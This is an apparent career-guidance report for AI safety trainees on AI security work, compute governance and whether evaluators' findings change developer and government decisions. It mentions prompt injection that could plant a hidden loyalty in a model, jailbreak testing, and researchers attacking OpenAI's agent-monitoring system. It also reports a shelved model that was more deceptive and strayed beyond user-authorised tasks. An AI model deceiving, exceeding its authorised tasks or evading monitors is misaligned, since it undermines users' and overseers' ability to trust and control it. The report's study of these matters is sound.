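The shortage in AI security is mainly of experienced people. One of Zabel and Muehlhauser's readers had hired security consultants, at $200 an hour or more, and found it no harder than usual hiring. Zabel and Muehlhauser replied that they mostly meant people who could work out how a state might attack an unusual organisation and design defences to match. A newcomer can't do that after a few months, and they warned that the training would be very challenging. They advised against switching unless people could accept that they might not find a relevant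 job within a couple of years.

Another objection is that having too many security specialists helps nobody, and that people with other IT skills should usually keep using them. A specialist can recommend that an evaluator update its servers, but somebody has to install the update without breaking the evaluations. An organisation with a good IT team and one security specialist may well be safer than one with a security team and no other technical staff. On this view, a trainee who ran cloud systems before a fellowship should apply for jobs like METR's infrastructure post instead of starting again as a junior security analyst. The objection is much weaker for a trainee straight from a mathematics degree, who has no IT experience to give up.

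Chaver lists deeper objections. A superintelligent AI might get past any defence, in which case only alignment would help. Strong security could also leave power in the hands of a few companies, or tempt a rival state to attack a data centre it can't steal from. Chaver finds these views reasonable but notes that security would be most valuable if AI became dangerous before anyone had solved alignment. Many security measures would also keep working if developers changed how they build models, whereas an interpretability method might not.

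### Routes into security

| Route | Length | Cost or pay | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, systems security | 12 weeks | $19,200 stipend, free housing and food | People with systems or security experience |
| Anthropic Fellows, AI security | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Strong Python programmers |
| AI Security Bootcamp, London 2025 | 4 weeks | Free, all expenses paid | People who know machine learning but not security |
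| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore 2026 | 7 days | Free, including accommodation but not travel | Security professionals with at least 5 years' experience |
| Warwick summer bootcamp | 8 weeks | £3,000, with some scholarships | Researchers |

The MATS stipend is for its next cohort, which starts in January 2027. MATS publishes no separate outcomes for the security track.

The Anthropic fellowship is the most promising of these for a typical trainee, because applicants don't need previous experience in security. Anthropic provides a mentor and about $15,000 a month for computing, and expects a public result such as a paper. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the total stipend at a little over $65,000. More than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers, and over 40% received full-time offers from Anthropic. Those figures cover all fellows, so the rates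 for security fellows could be quite different. The next round starts in January, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

Fellows mostly use open models and public services, and their projects are about using AI to secure code and infrastructure. This work is good practice for defending society but gives them little experience of guarding Anthropic's model weights.

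Bootcamps are shorter and closely resemble ARENA. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025) describes planned days that began with a lecture or a close look at a famous attack, followed by exercises in pairs. Participants studied cryptography, networks and the security of AI chips, then spent the last week on a project such as recreating a major cyberattack under controlled conditions. The AI Security Forum describes a similar free bootcamp. The University of Warwick's *AI Security & Safety* is the only one of these programmes that charges a fee.

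The second AI Security Bootcamp offered 10 to 12 places to experienced security professionals and required no knowledge of machine learning (*Applications open AI Security Bootcamp Singapore*, 2026). The first had spent four weeks teaching security to AI researchers, whereas this was a one-week course in AI. The change fits 80,000 Hours' view that AI is easier to learn than security. But the course overlapped with a large security conference in Singapore, so the organisers may simply have gone where the professionals were. The organisers did not report what jobs the London participants had found.

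Four weeks can give a tester useful habits but can't replace the seven years of experience Anthropic wants. For someone set on protecting model weights, an ordinary security job is probably the surest way in. Zabel and Muehlhauser's best guess was to join a strong team at a company like Google, or perhaps an agency such as the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ. Their essay prompted one reader to apply successfully for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google. Another reader suggested looking for a job with good mentors, real attackers to defend against and practice at breaking into systems, and warned that most start-ups don't take security seriously.

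This route would take a trainee out of AI safety for several years. Someone who expects dangerous AI by 2029 might finish the apprenticeship too late.

### Will the jobs last?

In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the release of its model Mythos because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mozilla used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, whereas an earlier Anthropic model had found 22, according to an Ars Technica report summarised on a job site beside Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer*. The British government then held hackathons in which experts and AI systems searched the public code of nine departments. They found 407 vulnerabilities for £13,000 in AI costs, or about £32 each, excluding the experts' pay, according to Leodex's *UK Government AI Hackathons Uncover 407 Vulnerabilities for $16K*.

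Learning to find common flaws by hand is therefore unlikely to be worth two years of a trainee's time. Jobs that involve working with physical hardware, guarding against untrustworthy employees or arguing with researchers about access should last longer, although AI will take over parts of these too. Anthropic's Security Labs is already trying out automated patching and software that looks for unusual behaviour on its networks.

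The more hopeful argument is that finding flaws faster creates more work fixing them. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, change the code without breaking anything else, and get users to install the new version. If a team can fix 20 flaws a month and AI starts to find 100, the backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 960 after a year, which gives the team's employer a strong reason to hire.

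But if AI also makes the team five times faster, the backlog never forms. In their first month with Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs than in the whole previous year, which suggests that fixing can speed up a lot. But Firefox has skilled developers who know the code well, while a hospital running 15-year-old software may have nobody who can change it. Any extra demand will probably be greatest in places like that hospital, and mostly for ordinary software and IT staff. This strengthens the advice that people with those skills should keep them.

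The job-board figures end in March 2026, a month before Mythos, so they can't show how employers responded to it. Employers haven't stopped recruiting. In September, UK AISI was looking for people to attack models, and both MATS and Anthropic will take new security fellows in January. Some of the jobs involve building the automation itself. For example, Anthropic has advertised for engineers with at least seven years' experience to develop new AI products for cybersecurity. These adverts don't show whether there are more security jobs than a year ago, or whether beginners are getting fewer of them.

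Security work may lose its value even where the jobs last. 80,000 Hours warns that AI changes so quickly that a security measure can soon become useless, and that some of what people build may never get much use. Trainees would probably do better to choose jobs that teach them to judge attacks and design systems, since knowledge of one model's weaknesses may be worthless by the next release.

### Catastrophic risk and ordinary commercial protection

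Companies pay most security staff to prevent ransomware, leaks of customer data and trouble with regulators. This work is worthwhile, but it would continue much the same if nobody worried about catastrophic AI. For this reason, 80,000 Hours excludes conventional security work with AI tools from its recommendation, and it notes that far fewer security professionals concentrate on the worst cases.

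The same technique can prevent different harms depending on the system it protects. Stopping prompt injection in a shop's chatbot may save the shop from paying false refunds, while stopping it in a coding agent that helps train the next model may prevent an attacker from planting a hidden loyalty in that model. At an interview, a trainee can ask what an attacker could do after a successful attack.

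Jobs at AI companies often mix the two. OpenAI's infrastructure engineers, for example, protect both model weights and users' data. A company has good commercial reasons to guard its weights from competitors, so it would probably pay for basic protection whatever its employees thought about catastrophe. It has less reason to pay for defences against a determined state, which are expensive and slow its researchers down. Chaver points out that the security customers currently demand can fall far short of the level needed to withstand a state.

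A security engineer therefore probably reduces catastrophic risk most by making that stronger protection practical enough to use. If Anthropic found in its mock environment that researchers lost half their working time under extreme isolation, its leaders would be unlikely to adopt it while competitors were close behind. The choice would be much easier if an engineer cut the loss to 5%.

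## How much carries over to compute governance

Governments can control AI chips more easily than data or algorithms, because few companies make the chips and the data centres that hold them are hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, also points out that officials can count chips and add up their speed, and that a seller can withhold a chip, whereas anyone who obtains a data set can copy it.

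Technical staff in compute governance mostly estimate how much computing went into a model, check where chips are, design hardware that resists tampering, or help write and enforce export rules. Alignment training is good preparation for making the estimates, but the other work depends much more on knowledge of hardware, cryptography, trade law and supply chains.

### Estimating a training run

Suppose an analyst works out from building permits and electricity use that a company has 20,000 AI chips in one data centre. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the analyst assumes 40% utilisation. If the company trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

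20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations.

Illinois's audit law has a threshold of 10^26. The company would cross it by training for 145 days instead of 90.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are uncertain. A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. If 10^15 is the speed with 16-bit numbers, the same chip can typically do twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers. The 90-day run could then reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cross the Illinois threshold in the same data centre. Someone who has trained models will know to ask which number format the company used.

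In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released this year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. This gave outside analysts an unusual chance to check their estimates. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that people usually overestimate the size of the company's training runs, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

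One of those people was Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10^26 operations, using 8-bit numbers and the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the number of chips. The new estimate assumes 16-bit numbers, a smaller model and less training text for a model of that size. It also has to be consistent with Anthropic's apparent earnings from running the model for customers, a separate clue to the model's size.

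An ARENA graduate who has built a transformer could follow most of this reasoning and, with practice, do it, but would have more to learn about electricity use, chip deliveries and company accounts. Other research also relies on such estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, combines data on training runs with a measure of models' abilities to work out how much progress came from computing power and how much from better software. If outsiders increasingly overestimate the computing power used, this method will understate software's contribution.

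### Timing a chip's reply

Regulators want to know where chips are because smugglers move so many of them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number is very uncertain because investigators can count only the schemes they have found.

In the most promising check, a server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, so no other chip can answer in its place. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Beijing, roughly 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds to answer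 a server in Singapore. A chip's owner can delay its replies, but that can only make the chip seem further away.

The check often fails for honest owners. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the shortest route. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 kilometres instead of about 7,500. Based on trials with real connection times, IAPS thought that chips close enough to pass might reply too slowly more than half the time. A regulator could assume the speed of fibre instead of the speed of light, so that a 10-millisecond round trip means a distance of at most 1,000 kilometres, but a smuggler with a fast radio link could then make a chip seem closer than it is.

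Using several servers narrows the area. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on rented chips that accepted the true site and ruled out nine of 11 false ones. A regulator could not have excluded the other two. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, which uses past measurements from each server to calculate the chip's most likely location. A trainee who is good at statistics could work on that without knowing much about chip design.

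Proving that the right chip replied is harder. An owner with a well-equipped laboratory might extract the secret key and leave a decoy to answer while the real chip goes elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify the chip by its physical quirks instead. Their program makes parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they do so. Tiny manufacturing differences make that order vary from chip to chip. The server sends a new random number each time, which changes the race, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

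On 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the method identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When the program ran twice and used the better match, it was right every time. That is promising, but a regulator would need to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips. Each run also took about 2.9 seconds. If an owner could finish a run 1% faster than the regulator expected, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 kilometres. Tee and Happel list such speed-ups among the problems still to solve.

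Tee did this work as a fellow at Pivotal, one of the nine fellowships in Clay's data, and Happel works at a hardware start-up called TamperSec. So a fellow can do useful hardware research, at least with an experienced partner. They developed the program by trial and error on rented chips, much as an alignment fellow might test a model. But they say it would be much easier to show that the program is secure with the manufacturer's private knowledge of how the chips work. A fellow can't get that knowledge from a fellowship or a few months of reading.

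Policy researchers also have to compare this check with simpler ones. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that his team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. The team still considers inspections a useful follow-up.

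IAPS estimated that a system for verifying chip locations would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The earlier estimate may assume fewer servers, since showing that a chip isn't in China takes less precision than finding out exactly where it is. Either sum is small compared with the value of the chips.

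### Hardware that resists its owner

Knowing where a chip is doesn't stop anyone from misusing it. A tamper-resistant chip could enforce a rule itself, for example by halting a training run at an agreed size unless a regulator had signed a permit to continue. One proposal, FlexHEG, would build in a secure processor for this kind of enforcement. Its designers have to assume that the owner can try to tamper with the chip in a laboratory, with plenty of money and no time limit.

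Existing chips probably aren't secure enough. Nvidia's H100 seems to have some protection against owners who reinstall older, weaker control software, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this is probably inadequate and suggests that manufacturers may need to make new chips. Major chip redesigns typically take two or three years. Even then, millions of older chips without the protection would still be running.

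Most of this work needs chip designers, cryptographers and people who know how to break into hardware. A trainee could help decide what the secure processor should detect, such as whether a chip is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. That advice is useful, but a hardware team might need it for only a few weeks a year. A trainee who wants to build the processor would have to spend years retraining as a hardware engineer.

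### Writing and enforcing export rules

Until 19 November, Chinese companies could often use chips they weren't allowed to import by renting them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, then brought in a rule to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

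This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. With 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations, so the score is the same. This rule therefore avoids the problem that complicates the Illinois threshold. The rule covers anyone who rents out more than about 750 such chips, and the imaginary company's 20,000 chips would be nearly 27 times the limit.

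Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 500 chips at each of two sites. Neither site is over the limit, but the rule counts their chips together if the sites are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Someone who has trained models across many chips can tell an official whether the connection is fast enough for both sites to work on one model, and whether a company could evade the rule by slowing it slightly. The official also has to decide what counts as "knowledge", who ultimately owns the customer and what happens if the customer changes after the sale, which are mostly questions for a trade lawyer.

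A trainee can get some practice without a government job by commenting on the BIS rule, which is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers the limit and how the rule combines sites to be among the main issues for companies to comment on. Someone outside the industry could submit a worked example of how a customer might avoid both.

Proposed laws benefit from the same kind of reading. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers are considering for this year's defence bill, would require exported chips to have a way of showing that nobody has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, noticed that the bill would allow "periodic" inspections, which smugglers might be able to predict. Rehman has no legal experience and hadn't researched the bill deeply, so a lawyer might disagree. But alignment research encourages the habit of noticing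 when an opponent could exploit a predictable test.

Lawmakers also need to know which objections to believe. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. A congressional office with an engineer on its staff could judge the association's claim without relying on a private remark.

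Enforcement has even less to do with training models. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), written for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced smuggling routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and information on company ownership. An analyst who reads Chinese and can find the owner of a shell company would be far more useful for this work than someone who can fine-tune a model.

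Inspectors need to be suspicious as well. In a case involving the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors allege that smugglers filled a site with dummy servers with copied serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as a law firm assistant during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) advises inspectors to check on arrival that the company representatives' credentials match those submitted beforehand, and to make sure the machines work. An engineer could strengthen the second check by running a short training job on a server and comparing its speed with the speed expected of the real chip.

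Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, and they rate this method highly. Feldgoise's team considers only physical inspections and timed replies adequate for now, and thinks inspections by mail are not secure enough. A newcomer could help settle this disagreement by trying to cheat each method.

### Who hires for this work

Think tanks that have worked on compute governance include RAND, IAPS, GovAI, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). *Techies Wanted* adds government agencies such as BIS and NIST, and suggests that chip makers, cloud providers and AI companies may have their own teams.

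| Work | Likely employers | Most useful background |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating training runs | Think tanks, Epoch AI | Training models, statistics |
| Checking locations | Think tanks, hardware start-ups, chip makers | Networks, cryptography, GPU programming |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Chip makers, hardware start-ups | Chip design, hardware security |
| Export rules | BIS, law firms, exporters, investigative nonprofits | Trade law, supply chains, languages |

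None of these employers seems to publish how many of its people work on compute. The CSET study had three authors and the IAPS study of inspections had two, so a think tank's compute team may be just a few people. If so, one good hire could make a noticeable difference, but there may be very few openings in any year.

BIS is larger, but its jobs carry the usual federal citizenship and clearance requirements and may offer less influence over AI rules than a trainee expects. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. That rule formally removed most of a January 2025 rule, including its controls on model weights, which the new administration had decided within four months not to enforce. Someone who had spent 2024 drafting those controls would have seen little result from the work.

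The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year. Avellar and Grunewald don't expect this to solve the agency's shortage of resources, and they favour checks that exporters or private auditors can carry out. No accreditation scheme for such auditors exists yet. If BIS sets one up, many of the new jobs could be at audit firms, where a trainee would compete with compliance specialists.

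The MATS fellowship has separate tracks for compute infrastructure and technical governance, as *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes. Very few people who chose compute infrastructure this summer received an offer, perhaps because MATS had few mentors in the subject or few applicants with the right background. Other fellowships also offer a way into compute governance. Avellar did part of the work on inspections as an IAPS fellow, and Tee's project at Pivotal shows that even a short fellowship can lead to a published result on hardware.

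### Whether chips still give control

Better training methods let a company produce the same model with fewer chips, so a fixed limit on chips can quickly lose its effect. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year (an assumed rate), training the same model would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in two years.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 20,000 chips | Time on 750 chips |
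|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 145 days | 10.6 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 48 days | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 16 days | 14 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 5 days | 5 months |

Today, a Chinese company that stayed just below the limit in the November rule would need more than a decade to train this model. Three years from now, it would need about five months. By then, developers with more chips would probably have far stronger models, so the rule could still preserve their lead. But if this model is already dangerous, that lead doesn't help much.

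This is why Kaplan's disclosure worried people who want international limits on AI. Some models below 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier, so a law that starts at that level could miss very capable models. backslashN called the news bad for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, because unmonitored groups may soon be big enough to matter. Another commenter thought secret projects would be easier than supporters of such agreements had assumed, and that a pause in AI development therefore couldn't last as long.

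Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most of this year's models, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and methods have since become three times as efficient, a new model of the same strength would need about 10^26. On those guesses, the threshold is about right for now, but another year of similar progress would make it too high.

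Legislators could lower the threshold every year, though it would then cover more and more ordinary models. They could also measure something other than operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same, so the limit would account for the improvement. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and coding. Alignment trainees study both stages and would understand the problem better than most export lawyers.

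Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that people will get around any single point of control, citing better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market. That is a good argument against relying on chip controls alone, but a weaker one against having them, because even leaky controls make a large secret project slower and more expensive.

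Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies find better training methods by running experiments, and those need chips too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a company halves its research compute but keeps the same human and AI labour, progress falls to about 73% of its former pace. To halve the pace, the company would have to cut research compute by nearly 80%. The exponents are uncertain, but Tadepalli argues that research compute is important whether or not this exact formula holds. On this view, regulators should focus more on the total compute a company uses for research and less on the size of a single training run.

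*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a way to slow AI progress. AI companies would regularly disclose what they use their chips for, independent auditors would check the disclosures, and the companies would then move chips away from making AI more capable. In one of the paper's illustrations, the share of a company's computing used for that work falls from 64% to 19%. By Tadepalli's formula, this would slow software progress to about 58% of its former pace if labour stayed the same.

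Auditing those disclosures would suit alignment trainees much better than inspecting warehouses. Suppose a company uses its chips for a week to run a model on a million coding problems. The company might be testing the model's safety or producing material to train the next one. To tell which, an auditor would have to read the code, find out where the answers went and know how companies use such answers in reinforcement learning. Trainees who have trained models this way would know what to look for. But the jobs won't exist unless companies agree to the audits or governments require them.

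## Whether the work changes what developers and governments do

Outsiders already test the leading AI models, and some now work inside the companies that build them, although few laws require either. Whether this reduces risk depends on what happens after they report a problem. A finding can change a decision, leading someone to do something they probably wouldn't have done otherwise. It can also merely inform a decision, if the people responsible use it but might well have decided the same way without it. Sometimes there is no public sign that anyone acted on it.

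| Finding | Who could act on it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in safeguards that UK AISI reported | AI companies | Changed small decisions |
| UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos | Governments | Informed decisions |
| UK AISI's test of two OpenAI models on its hardest network | Britain's cyber agency | Changed a decision |
| The same test | OpenAI | Informed a decision at most |
| Irving's advice on the Seoul Commitments | Governments and AI companies | Informed a decision |
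| METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is speeding up | Anthropic | None visible |
| OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Changed a large decision |

### Weaknesses that companies fixed

UK AISI attacks models' safeguards and tells the developers what it finds, and developers have fixed weaknesses it reported. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes a general process in which people inside and outside the company search for jailbreaks, OpenAI fixes the problems, and it then tries the old jailbreaks on the new model. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had also introduced new training methods to make the model resist jailbreaks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the testing alone.

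A company that fixes its product after a tester reports a fault has changed a decision, but it usually gives up little by doing so. The fix protects the company's reputation and rarely delays a release for long. OpenAI also doesn't separate the faults outsiders found from those its own staff found, and its staff might have discovered many of the same jailbreaks a few weeks later.

METR does similar work on the software that monitors AI agents inside companies. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. According to *Reflections on AISI*, no developer had such defences when UK AISI began its research on AI control, so its researchers had to simulate them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors. Irving welcomes this without claiming that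 UK AISI caused it, and the companies had their own reasons to watch their agents more closely.

The effect of such work would be easier to trace if evaluators published each recommendation next to the company's response. METR did something like this in 2025 for gpt-oss, models whose weights OpenAI released publicly. It published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments and details of what OpenAI did about them.

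### Claude Mythos and the governments

UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and that it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos later finished the range in six of ten attempts. That improvement could be luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. UK AISI noted that both networks were small and undefended, and that the model began with access to them.

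Irving writes that these results received "wide pick-up" in the British and other governments, but doesn't name a decision that depended on them. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years. Martin reports the warning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) but doesn't connect it to UK AISI's tests. The agencies could also have relied on Anthropic's own account of Mythos, or on secret work.

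A government test may still have added something that Anthropic could not, because officials had asked whether the claims about Mythos were hype, and a company can't settle that by describing its own product. UK AISI had no model to sell, so its results were probably more convincing to a sceptical minister. But Anthropic itself made the decision that most directly limited the danger, which was to delay the release.

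Software makers issued patches at record rates after the Five Eyes warning, and by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The warning may have helped defenders get ahead of attackers, or the threat may have developed more slowly than the agencies expected.

### The network that was supposed to hold

UK AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. This took five months and involved the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for the model to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on cyberattacks, reviewed the design.

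| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour UK AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before.

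The test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody defended the network during the runs, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended.

UK AISI published the results on 1 December, and the NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, put fewer systems on the open internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC had warned about AI-assisted attacks before, but this advice was explicitly a reaction to Zero Energy, so it is the clearest case here of a government body acting because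 of an evaluation. Many organisations take weeks to install a patch, so it is unclear how many will follow the advice.

The effect on OpenAI is harder to see. UK AISI finished testing an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November. OpenAI released the model about five days later and said that it met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. UK AISI's December report supports that rating for both Astra models. OpenAI may have seen the test results privately before the launch, and they may have made the company more confident in the rating or more careful about safeguards, but there is no public evidence of this.

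An outside test adds the most when it contradicts the company's own assessment. If OpenAI had rated the model as less dangerous and UK AISI had then broken into Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, OpenAI would have had to change the rating or explain why not. When the results match OpenAI's rating, the public no longer has to take OpenAI's word for it, but the match gives OpenAI no reason to act differently.

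### The wording of the Seoul Commitments

Irving had been at the institute for a few days in 2024 when officials asked for help with the wording of the Seoul Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made at a summit that May. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Irving's task was to make sure the technical details were right.

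The wording of these commitments matters because a company can meet a threshold that measures the wrong thing without being safer, much as Nvidia could redesign its chips around the first American export rule. The advice informed the commitments and may have improved them, but Irving doesn't identify a phrase that changed as a result, and the governments would presumably have reached some agreement without the advice.

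Outsiders probably had more influence on the idea behind the commitments. In September 2023 METR had argued for "responsible scaling policies", in which a company ties its precautions to its models' measured abilities. By February 2025 it could list safety policies from at least eight companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. The "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a framework of this kind. So an evaluator's proposal may have helped to create the scale that OpenAI used three years later, even though UK AISI's test of that model seems to have changed nothing at the company. Some developers might have written such policies anyway, though how many is unknown.

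### The model that OpenAI withheld

The largest change in a developer's plans followed the company's own tests. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, added that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks its users authorised.

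In a case like this, insiders have the advantage of seeing a model months before outsiders do, and they can keep testing while the company trains it. OpenAI also formally allows its own alignment evaluation to block a model, even from use inside the company. It writes that outside testers' evaluations "supplement" the ones it carries out under its own framework. An outsider who finds the same fault has to persuade someone at the company that it matters.

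This counts against Irving's advice that many safety researchers should leave AI companies, at least for people whose jobs give them a say over releases. It matters less for a junior researcher whose team has no such role. It is also only one case, and withholding the model delayed OpenAI by perhaps only a month. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. It is much less clear whether its leaders would accept a year's delay while competitors moved ahead, which is when outside pressure would matter most.

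Outsiders may also have helped to raise the standard that the model failed to meet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents. METR had investigated one of these, the Hugging Face incident, and published its report in late August. The report could plausibly have made OpenAI's leaders more cautious a month later. But the incident itself seems a more likely cause, since OpenAI's own agents were involved and its staff knew about it before METR did.

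It is difficult to compare the influence of evaluators inside AI companies with that of evaluators outside them. Outside evaluators usually publish what they find, so there is a public record of their warnings that were ignored. A company decides whether to announce that its own tests stopped a model, and it is even less likely to announce that its managers overruled those tests.

### Who can stop a release

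Most of the people described here can only advise.

| Who | Power over a release | What they can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The company's leaders | Can stop it | – |
| The company's own testers | Can stop it if the leaders have given them that authority | Warn the leaders |
| METR's team at Anthropic | None | Publish, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | None | Publish, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
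| UK AISI | None | Test, publish and advise ministers |
| CAISSI | None | Test models if developers agree, and advise officials |
| European Commission | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Demand information and impose fines |

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission legal powers over AI models, so a technical job at its AI Office is closer to that authority than one at UK AISI or METR. Junior staff wouldn't decide whether to use the powers, which would be a serious step. But a developer has to answer the office's questions, whereas it can decline an invitation from METR.

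American federal AI safety policy relies mostly on companies' goodwill. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News reported that the administration hadn't said how it would check that they comply. The ABC report compares this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI can't set binding standards for AI models, and it has largely stopped publishing.

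### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

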